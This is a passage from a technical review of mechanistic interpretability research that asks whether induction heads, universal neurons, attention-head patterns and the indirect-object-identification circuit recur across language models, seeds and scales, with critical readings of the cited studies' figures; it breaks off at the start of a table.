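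Bajaj and colleagues report average induction scores of 0.26 to 0.54 per model. That would mean that a typical head gives a quarter to a half of its attention to a single position among more than a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a few specialised heads. The ranking of heads evidently contains some information, since ablating the top-ranked heads had a different effect from ablating random ones, but the scores are poor evidence of how common induction heads are in these models.

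### What determines when the heads form

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after billions of tokens, while other researchers have seen them after tens or hundreds of millions. Aoyama and colleagues found that most of this variation comes from two training settings. The batch size B is the number of text sequences the model processes before each update to its weights, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads form is approximately

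e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. But the larger batch uses 32 times as many tokens per update, so the heads form after about 407 million tokens instead of 46 million. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Including model size did not significantly improve the prediction, and three seeds of the same configuration gave similar results.

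All the Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per update, so if previous-token heads follow a similar rule, we would expect the close agreement Trott found between model sizes. Models from two developers who use different batch sizes could form the same circuit at very different points in training. Forming a circuit after a similar number of tokens is therefore evidence of a shared mechanism only when the training settings also match.

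Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token from an earlier pair reappeared (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30%, but not at 10% or 20%. At 10% reliability, they didn't form even when 90% of tokens were repeats. In a separate experiment on natural text, models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them. Long passages of natural text contain enough reliable repetition for induction heads to form, partly because names and technical terms recur and partly because tokenizers split words into fragments that reappear together.

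The way developers build a model can also determine where the heads end up. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models of about 3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. Another was "grown", which means that it started with four layers and the researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of layers during training. The third was "looped" and applied one block of eight layers twice. (It had fewer distinct parameters as a result.)

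All three models developed strong induction heads, but the arrangement differed. In the grown model, the twelve strongest descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from just two of those four. Copies of a head appeared at the same index in layers separated by multiples of four. The looped model had a similar repetition, but the ordinary one didn't. The evidence for universality comes from comparing the three models with one another, because the twelve heads in the grown model didn't develop independently.

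### Whether the heads matter

A model can contain induction heads without relying on them much, and how much it relies on them depends on the task. In few-shot learning, the model has to infer a task from a few examples. For instance, the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →" calls for "slow", which the model can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which was how much a model's predictions of ordinary text improve as the context gets longer.

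*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) identified heads that carry a representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To score a head, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer illustrate the task. They then replace the head's output with its average output on correct examples and measure how far this restores the right answer. Heads with high scores are called function-vector heads.

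In *Which attention heads matter for in-context learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) concluded that few-shot performance depends mainly on function vector heads, many of which behave like induction heads earlier in training. If so, finding induction heads in many models explains less about how large models learn tasks from examples than Olsson and colleagues had hoped. It is also harder to compare models, because the same head can change category during training.

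Kapl and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their three models. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they excluded the top 2% of one type from the ranking of the other before ablation. In all three models, ablating function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot performance on 19 tasks, while ablating induction heads did more damage to the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. The two claims are therefore compatible, because they concern different abilities that are both called in-context learning.

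The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both abilities than the ordinary model did. Late in long passages, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting the next token in those two models, but not in the ordinary one. Finding induction heads in a new model therefore doesn't show how much it depends on them, even if someone has measured this dependence in another model trained on the same text.

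Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to separate the presence of induction heads from their importance by encouraging the heads to form. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and trained others with the same amount of computation on text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers in the models that saw copying exercises than in those that didn't, but this didn't make the models consistently better at few-shot tasks.

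They then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on 19 simple few-shot tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With copying exercises: induction heads | With copying exercises: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
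| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, ablating induction heads hurt the models trained on ordinary text more than those trained with copying exercises. Sabry and Belz conclude that the copying exercises produced redundant heads, while ordinary text produced heads that the model depended on.

The figures support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17%, which indicates that the measurements are very noisy. At 0.5 billion, the gap between ablating induction heads and ablating random heads was 10.4 points for the model trained on ordinary text and 14.1 points for the one trained with copying exercises, the reverse of the ranking at 1 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text relied more on its induction heads, but it also had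 higher induction scores and more heads with a positive score, so importance and presence did not diverge. The simpler finding, that encouraging induction heads in small models didn't improve few-shot performance, is better supported.

### Successor heads and retrieval heads

Successor heads, a type of attention head defined by its function, also recur across model families. They make the model more likely to output the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "8" after "7". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

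Retrieval heads copy a relevant detail out of a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues found these heads in every long-context model they examined, across four families. They made up less than 5% of the heads in each model. Removing them led models to invent answers, while removing other heads did not have the same effect. These findings show that different models have heads that perform the same function, but they don't show that the surrounding circuits match.

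### Why induction is so common

Trott gives two reasons to expect induction heads in almost any language model. First, copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token helps predict the next token, which is the task models train on. Second, the mechanism is a rule about tokens, which every such model processes, rather than a category that people bring to the model. Researchers can therefore run the same test with random tokens on any transformer without first agreeing on what a concept means.

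The circuit is also easy to form, since two heads are enough and, at least in the network that Singh and colleagues trained, any head in the second layer could learn the second role. Researchers have even reported induction in Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads.

But a circuit can be useful for predicting the training text and still rarely develop. Sabry and Belz also trained models on exercises in which the second copy ran backwards, so that "A B C" continued as "C B A". Heads that attend in this backward pattern hardly formed, probably because a transformer processes text from left to right. A token's vector can include information about earlier tokens but not later ones, so the previous-token trick has no direct backward equivalent. The circuits most likely to recur may be those that are both useful for the training task and easy to express in the architecture.

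Most things that safety researchers want to find in a model lack these advantages. There is no random-token test for deception or a harmful goal, and models could represent either in several ways that predict text equally well. Even for induction, the tests show only that literal copying recurs across models. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads also match similar tokens, which would let them continue a pattern of translations or categories. To compare that ability across models, researchers would need to know which tokens each model treats as similar, which depends on the features it has learned.

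## The same model retrained from different random seeds

Changing only the random seed is the mildest test of universality, because the architecture, the training text and all other settings stay the same. If a feature or circuit doesn't reappear under a new seed, we have little reason to expect it in another developer's model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) chose this test to get a rough upper limit on how similar less closely related models could be.

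### Matching neurons by what activates them

Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, each trained from a different seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and recorded the activations of every neuron. For each neuron in one copy, they then took three steps:

1. Compute its correlation with every neuron in each of the other four copies, and keep the highest value for each copy.
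2. Repeat the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons.
3. Subtract the second result from the first, and average over the four copies.

The random mixtures provide a baseline. With tens of thousands of candidates, a few will correlate fairly well with almost any neuron. If a random mixture matches as well as the best single neuron does, the match is no evidence that individual neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation, the average correlation of its best matches minus the average baseline, was above 0.5. To take invented numbers, a neuron whose best matches have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, with an average baseline of 0.25, has an excess correlation of 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 and counts as universal.

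In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, though the paper gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small, so the paper's abstract gives a range of "1-5%". A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had one in the others too, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to five copies of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. The share of neurons that count as universal therefore depends on the threshold, but even at 0.4, almost nine in ten had no close counterpart.

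Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow. Their figures are not enough to show whether this is true, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT2-small (124 million parameters) than to GPT2-medium (355 million), yet its share matches GPT2-medium's.

### What the recurring neurons do

Most universal neurons are inactive on nearly all text and very active on a little of it, which is what one would expect of a neuron that represents one specific property. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

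| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or word fragment |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it (found for 18 of the 26 letters) |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | A grammatical feature, such as negation or a plural |
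| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada |

Some families contain many near-duplicate neurons within a single model, including 105 tied to the marker at the beginning of a text. There are therefore fewer distinct recurring features than universal neurons.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons directly raise or lower the logits of a recognisable set of tokens. One neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years, and another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that promote tokens became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. This pattern describes the mix of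 roles at each depth, so it can hold even where individual neurons have no counterpart in the other models.

A few neurons act less directly. One in the final layer of GPT2-medium has almost no direct effect on any logit, but when Gurnee and colleagues raised its activation, the model became less confident while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Others effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the marker at the beginning of the text, which causes the head to add very little to the residual stream.

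Nandan and colleagues tested how much universal neurons matter in GPT-2 small by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to "all non-universal neurons" changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result would mean that the model works almost as well without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The paper's methods description mentions "control" neurons, so the comparison may have involved a smaller set. If so, the result supports only the claim that universal neurons matter more than the average neuron.

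### Matching attention heads by where they attend

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran a much larger retraining experiment on attention heads. They trained 50 models in each of 24 configurations, which varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had MLPs, and the training algorithm (Adam or AdamW). They also trained five copies of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with each algorithm. This gave them 1,210 models in 26 configurations, with between 7 million and 124 million parameters per model.

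They compared heads by their attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table showing how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. Because its rows and columns stand for tokens instead of directions in the residual stream, patterns from two models are directly comparable. The stability score for a head takes four steps:

1. Run the same prompt through two models, and compute the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of a candidate head in the same layer of the other model. This means multiplying the corresponding entries, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both patterns (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).
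2. Average the similarity over all the prompts, of which there were 100 in the main experiments.
3. Do this for every head in that layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with every other retrained model, and average the results.

Here is an invented example with a three-token prompt. Each cell shows how a token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it.

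| Head | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Candidate X | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Candidate Y | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

For X, the products add up to 2.33 and the two lengths are 1.575 and 1.490, so the similarity is 0.99. For Y, the products add up to 1.99 and both lengths are 1.575, so the similarity is 0.80. If X and Y score 0.91 and 0.84 on a second prompt, their averages are 0.95 and 0.82, so X is the best match. If the best matches in two further models score 0.85 and 0.75, the head's stability is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.85.

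Y scores 0.80 even though its third token attends mainly to a different position. Any two heads match to some extent, because no entry can be negative and the first token can attend only to itself. A stability of 0.70 is therefore a weaker match than it sounds.

In an 8-layer model with MLPs and eight heads per layer, trained with Adam, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the output. The least stable layer in the 8-layer and 12-layer models was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Bali and colleagues also allowed a head to be matched with heads in other layers, which raised the scores slightly, but stability still dipped in the middle layers.

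Some of that dip may reflect how much the heads within a layer resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same early or late layer are much alike, while those in the middle layers are the most distinctive. When the heads in a layer are nearly interchangeable, any of them is easy to match. Heads that are switched off, in the sense Gurnee and colleagues describe, would match almost perfectly even if they do different things when active.

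Stability also fell sharply as prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues tested this by cutting the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 tokens. They attribute the decline to the greater variety of ways that more tokens can interact. Part of it probably comes from how the score is calculated, since the first token's fixed attention makes up a larger share of a short pattern than of a long one.

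### Training settings and the importance of unstable heads

AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, clearly raised stability in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. It made little difference to the shallower models with MLPs. It barely changed the quality of the models' predictions, so two developers could train models that predict about equally well, yet findings about individual heads could carry over to a new seed much better for one model than for the other.

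Bali and colleagues suspect that instability comes from weights growing large during training, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations. But eight of the 26 have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the other 18, the correlation was always negative but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

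Instability would matter less if the unstable heads had little effect on the model's predictions, so Bali and colleagues ablated each head in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. Unstable heads tended to matter more in deeper layers, relative to the other heads in the same layer. They describe the correlations for individual layers as small and somewhat noisy, and each correlation uses only 8 to 16 heads. The result is a reason to worry that the heads most worth explaining are the hardest to find again, but it is far from proof.

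The residual stream appeared more stable across seeds than the attention heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Rotating one model's stream doesn't change its CKA with the other. CKA was consistently higher than the stability of the heads in the same models. But the two measures have different scales, so the higher CKA doesn't by itself show that the stream is more stable. Different sets of heads could still plausibly add up to a similar stream, which would explain why the retrained models behave so similarly.

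### Ten seeds of Pythia

Most researchers cannot afford to train dozens of language models, but they can study those released with *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It added 45 training runs of Pythia, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 snapshots per run. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

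Models of the same size trained from different seeds generally reached similar accuracy at similar points in training, but they often gave different answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement with the original seed's model settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were four options, each chosen equally often, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models compute their answers in the same way.

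The team also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' activations. The probes worked about equally well across seeds. Because each model had its own probes, this shows that every model represents the information, but not that they all use the same directions or components to do so.

Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, went wrong during training, with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Anyone who studied only one of those runs could have mistaken the effects of its failure for properties of the architecture.

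### Ambiguous words in Pythia-14M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used the Pythia seeds to study how models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They tested how well the distance between a model's two vectors for each word predicted people's ratings of how closely the two meanings are related. They also looked for heads that attend from "lamb" back to "marinated" or "friendly".

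In the original Pythia-14M, ablating two particular heads in layer 3 hurt performance more than ablating two other heads from the same layer. Rivière and Trott measured performance and attention again on nine seeds of the model. All nine improved sharply at similar points in training, and attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to that word most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who ablated only layer 3 heads in each seed could wrongly conclude that about half the models solve the problem differently.

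This evidence partly overlaps with Trott's finding that previous-token heads form at regular times but in varying layers. In these sentences, the informative word comes directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would pass the attention test. One of the two heads in the original model seems to be a previous-token head. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". They didn't run this check or the ablations on the other seeds, so the heads in layers 3 and 4 may not all serve the same function.

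### Functions spread over several components

All these comparisons match one component with one other, so they can miss what two models share. Suppose a head in one model divides its attention evenly between two tokens, while another model has a separate head for each token. The best match scores only 0.71 at that position, although the two heads together cover the same tokens. Heads in the middle of the 8-layer model score close to this, so their low stability could mean that the same functions recur but are divided among heads differently.

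Li and colleagues found that small groups of neurons in image networks matched better than single neurons did. Nandan and colleagues and Bali and colleagues both match heads one at a time, and Nandan and colleagues list not comparing groups as a limitation of their work.

Some evidence suggests that language models spread functions across several heads. When Rivière and Trott ablated six promising heads in Pythia-410M, the effect was tiny and had disappeared by the last layer, probably because other heads had overlapping functions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked the heads that mattered most for copying in individual text samples. Most models used many of the same heads from one sample to the next, but the sets weren't identical. If the important heads vary between inputs to a single model, they are unlikely to match perfectly between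 two models.

Matching can also overstate how much two seeds share, because two heads with identical attention patterns can copy different information. The low scores are therefore not a strict lower bound on the overlap.

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They left that remark out of the published version's conclusion, but in both versions they propose repeating the experiment on features extracted from the activations. Researchers usually extract such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of learned features. Training the autoencoder also involves its own random seed.

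### Only small models

The largest models in these seed comparisons have 355 million parameters in the work on neurons, 124 million in the work on the stability of attention heads, and 410 million among the Pythia seeds. The models are this small mainly because training a larger model several times is expensive. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture from different seeds, but had not made them public.

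In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different seeds, data orders and data subsets. The resulting models assigned different probabilities to the next token, but these became more similar as training went on. This comparison covers only the models' outputs, so it can't show whether their components also converged.

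The smaller Pythia models were a good guide to the larger ones. The information that probes could read out developed similarly across sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. But the largest model compared had only 410 million parameters, and probes show what information is available, not which neurons or heads carry it. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where the share of matching components could be higher or lower than in GPT-2.

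## One sentence-completion task solved by several models

A single head or neuron can recur in a second model but play a different role there. A more demanding test of universality is whether separately trained models solve the same task with the same set of interacting parts. Researchers have tested this most often with indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject.

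### The circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. It describes a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. It attributes this algorithm to 26 attention heads of seven types.

| Head type | Where it acts | What it mainly attends to | What it does |
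|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Copies "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Signals that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Sends the same signal by a more direct route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
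| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies, most often "Mary" | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

Here the induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John" instead of promoting "went", as they ordinarily would. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name and which position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers may hedge against confident mistakes.

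They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They replaced a head's normal output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the route to one later component. This separates the head's direct effect on that component from any effect through other heads.

The circuit accounts for most of the behaviour. With everything outside it ablated, the logit difference between the two names was still 87% of the full model's 3.56. If the model works by spotting repeats, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" should make it prefer "John" more often, and it did. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting an extra "John" in the same place had no such effect.

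But the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and for some sets the gap was 87% of the original logit difference. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. So ablation can miss name movers that a model normally uses, as it can with induction heads.

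When they first looked at a second model, GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name.

### Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues present the best evidence that the circuit recurs. They followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens and extracted circuits for four simple tasks, including this one. The smallest model never learned to identify indirect objects, so the comparison for this task starts with the 160-million-parameter model.

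Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance held steady because other heads took over the copying.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads by measuring how much of each step the expected head types accounted for. For example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and divided the effect on the logit difference by the effect of ablating every earlier component that feeds the name movers. If, hypothetically, the first ablation reduced the logit difference by 1.2 and the second by 2, the S-inhibition heads would account for 60% of that step. The measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable through training once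 the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models.

This is evidence for functional and relational correspondence in Trott's terms: heads with the same jobs, connected in the same order. Since the test begins with the known head types, a share of 50% also leaves room for a good deal of machinery that differs between models. Two differences did show up:

- The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do.
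- Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict, help Pythia by lowering the wrong name. In GPT-2 small they lower the right one.

The Pythia models all have the same architecture, training recipe and training text. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results extend to other model families, or to harder tasks that allow more varied solutions.

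### Separately trained English and Chinese models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, with a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM that has the same architecture and number of parameters. They translated the task's sentences into Chinese and ran path patching on both models. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability in 99.5% of cases, and CPM did so in 84.5%.

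GPT-2 small and CPM contained largely the same circuit, with duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in the same roles. The main difference was again in how the models lower a name's score. GPT-2 small had negative name movers, while CPM had a copy-suppression head that takes its input directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the repeated name's score. In this respect CPM is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small, despite the difference in language.

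This is better evidence for universality than the Pythia results, because the two models share no training text and the researchers applied the same method to both. It still covers only one pair of small models with the same architecture.

The other grammar experiments compare languages within one multilingual model. Zhang and colleagues found that BLOOM-560M used similar heads for the English and Chinese versions of the task. The heads' activation frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. They then gave Qwen2-0.5B a past-tense task, which requires changing the verb's form in English ("walk", "walked") but not in Chinese. The model used a copying head in both languages, but it used a past-tense head frequently only in English, where it also relied on its MLPs to change the verb's form.

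Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, ran a similar experiment on subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families. They patched each head and measured how much this restored the right verb ending. Each model used similar heads for languages that conjugate their verbs, and these overlapped much less with the heads it used for languages without conjugation. English fell in between, and was closer to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, the only form with an added ending ("she walks").

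Gidi and colleagues never match heads between models, so they can't say whether Llama's agreement heads correspond to Gemma's. They do find that languages with similar grammar share heads in all five model families. A researcher could reasonably expect the same pattern in a sixth family without knowing which heads are involved.

### Three models with different decisive heads

Xu (2026), in the single-author preprint *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. The preprint compares three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through 8 of 64 small "expert" networks instead of one MLP.

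Xu selected heads by where they attend, ablated them as a group, and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. As a control, he ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in ten draws. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets where Xu tabulates it.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
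|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers (top 5) | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition (top 5) | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The most important heads are therefore the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and the name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits transfers to a new model even though the circuit itself does not.

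The figures support a milder conclusion, that S-inhibition heads contribute in all three models, which fits the circuit in GPT-2 small. Accuracy here depends both on whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John" and on whether it predicts a name at all. OLMoE starts at only 58.6%, although it prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, because other words often outrank both names. The 26-point gain from ablating its previous-token heads can only come from the right name overtaking those other words. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cut the logit difference, the measure that Wang and colleagues used, from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating these heads also lowered accuracy in Pythia and OLMo by almost the same number of points.

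The evidence against name movers in Pythia is also weak. Xu picks them by attention alone, but negative name movers attend to the same word and lower its logit, so a group of five could contain both kinds. Backup heads could also hide the effect of ablating name movers by taking over their role. Pythia plainly uses these later heads, because when Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, which means the subject now had a slightly higher logit than the correct name.

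The previous-token result is harder to explain away. These heads belong to the original circuit, where they feed the induction heads, but ablating Pythia's induction heads lowered its score by only one point. Pythia must rely on its previous-token heads for something else, which the other two models don't seem to do. The result is less certain because Xu's table of ten-draw controls omits these heads. The paper describes their effect as infinitely larger than the control, but it describes the effect of OLMo's S-inhibition heads the same way, and the ten draws reduced that ratio to 4.8.

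Xu tested one copy of each model, and the three differ in architecture, training text or both. He acknowledges that different heads could be decisive with a different random seed. This is a real possibility, because Bali and colleagues found that attention patterns were unstable between retrained models.

### A disputed score for GPT-2 small

Xu also says that GPT-2 small can't do the task. He reports that it ranked the right name first on 13% of prompts and preferred it to the subject on 57%, where chance would give 50%. On the second measure, Wang and colleagues report 99.3% over 100,000 sentences, and Zhang and colleagues report 99.5%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy. Differences in prompts and scoring rules are unlikely to explain the gap between 99% and 57%.

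The "GPT-2 124M" in Xu's table may have GPT-2's design but different training text. His companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists FineWeb among its training sources, and that collection of web text appeared years after GPT-2. Neither paper confirms this explanation, so the conflict remains unresolved. It doesn't affect the results for the three larger models, but it does undermine Xu's suggestion that models need about a billion parameters to do the task reliably. BLOOM-560M, with only 560 million parameters, preferred the right name every time in English.

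### Three more tasks, and a much larger model

Xu repeated the experiment on three other tasks:

- **Later year:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Next item:** continue a series of days, months or numbers.
- **Matching city:** after reading which of two people lives in which city, name the city of one of them.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
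|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Heads that attend to the first year: −69 | Same type: −1 | Previous-token: −6 |
| Next item | Heads that attend to the current item: −38 | Same type: −81 | Previous-token: −58 |
| Matching city | Heads that attend to the right city: +37 | Previous-token: −32 | Previous-token: −38 |

Xu stresses that no two of his twelve combinations of task and model have the same most important heads with a comparable effect size. This standard is easy to meet because effect sizes nearly always differ. On the city task, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, and their drops are similar. OLMo's 81-point drop on the next-item task is also less specific to its most important heads than it looks, because the drop for random heads in the same first layer averages 57.5 points.

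On the city task, ablating the five heads in Pythia that looked most relevant raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the right city. A researcher who matched circuits by attention patterns alone would have concluded that these heads solve the task, when they were lowering the model's accuracy.

Xu suspects that mixture-of-experts models in general rely on previous-token heads for such tasks, since OLMoE did so on three out of four. OLMoE was the only such model in the comparison, so this is a guess for others to test. He adds that if the differences between models persist at 70 billion parameters and above, researchers would have to find the circuits separately in each model.

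Few researchers have studied models of that size. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how Chinchilla, a closed DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The usual methods identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter of the right answer. Some of these heads partly represented an option's place in the list, such as "the third item". When the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels, this explained only part of what the heads did. The study shows that the methods can work on a large model, but because it covers only one model, it doesn't show whether circuits found in smaller models also appear in larger ones.

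### How the method shapes the circuit

Some disagreement between models comes from how researchers define a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, in the passive voice, or with letters in place of names. They found a separate circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on the other versions. Their faithfulness score is

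faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

where each term is a logit difference and the baseline is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the second version than that version's own circuit, by more than random variation would explain.

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Neither |
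|---|---|---|---|
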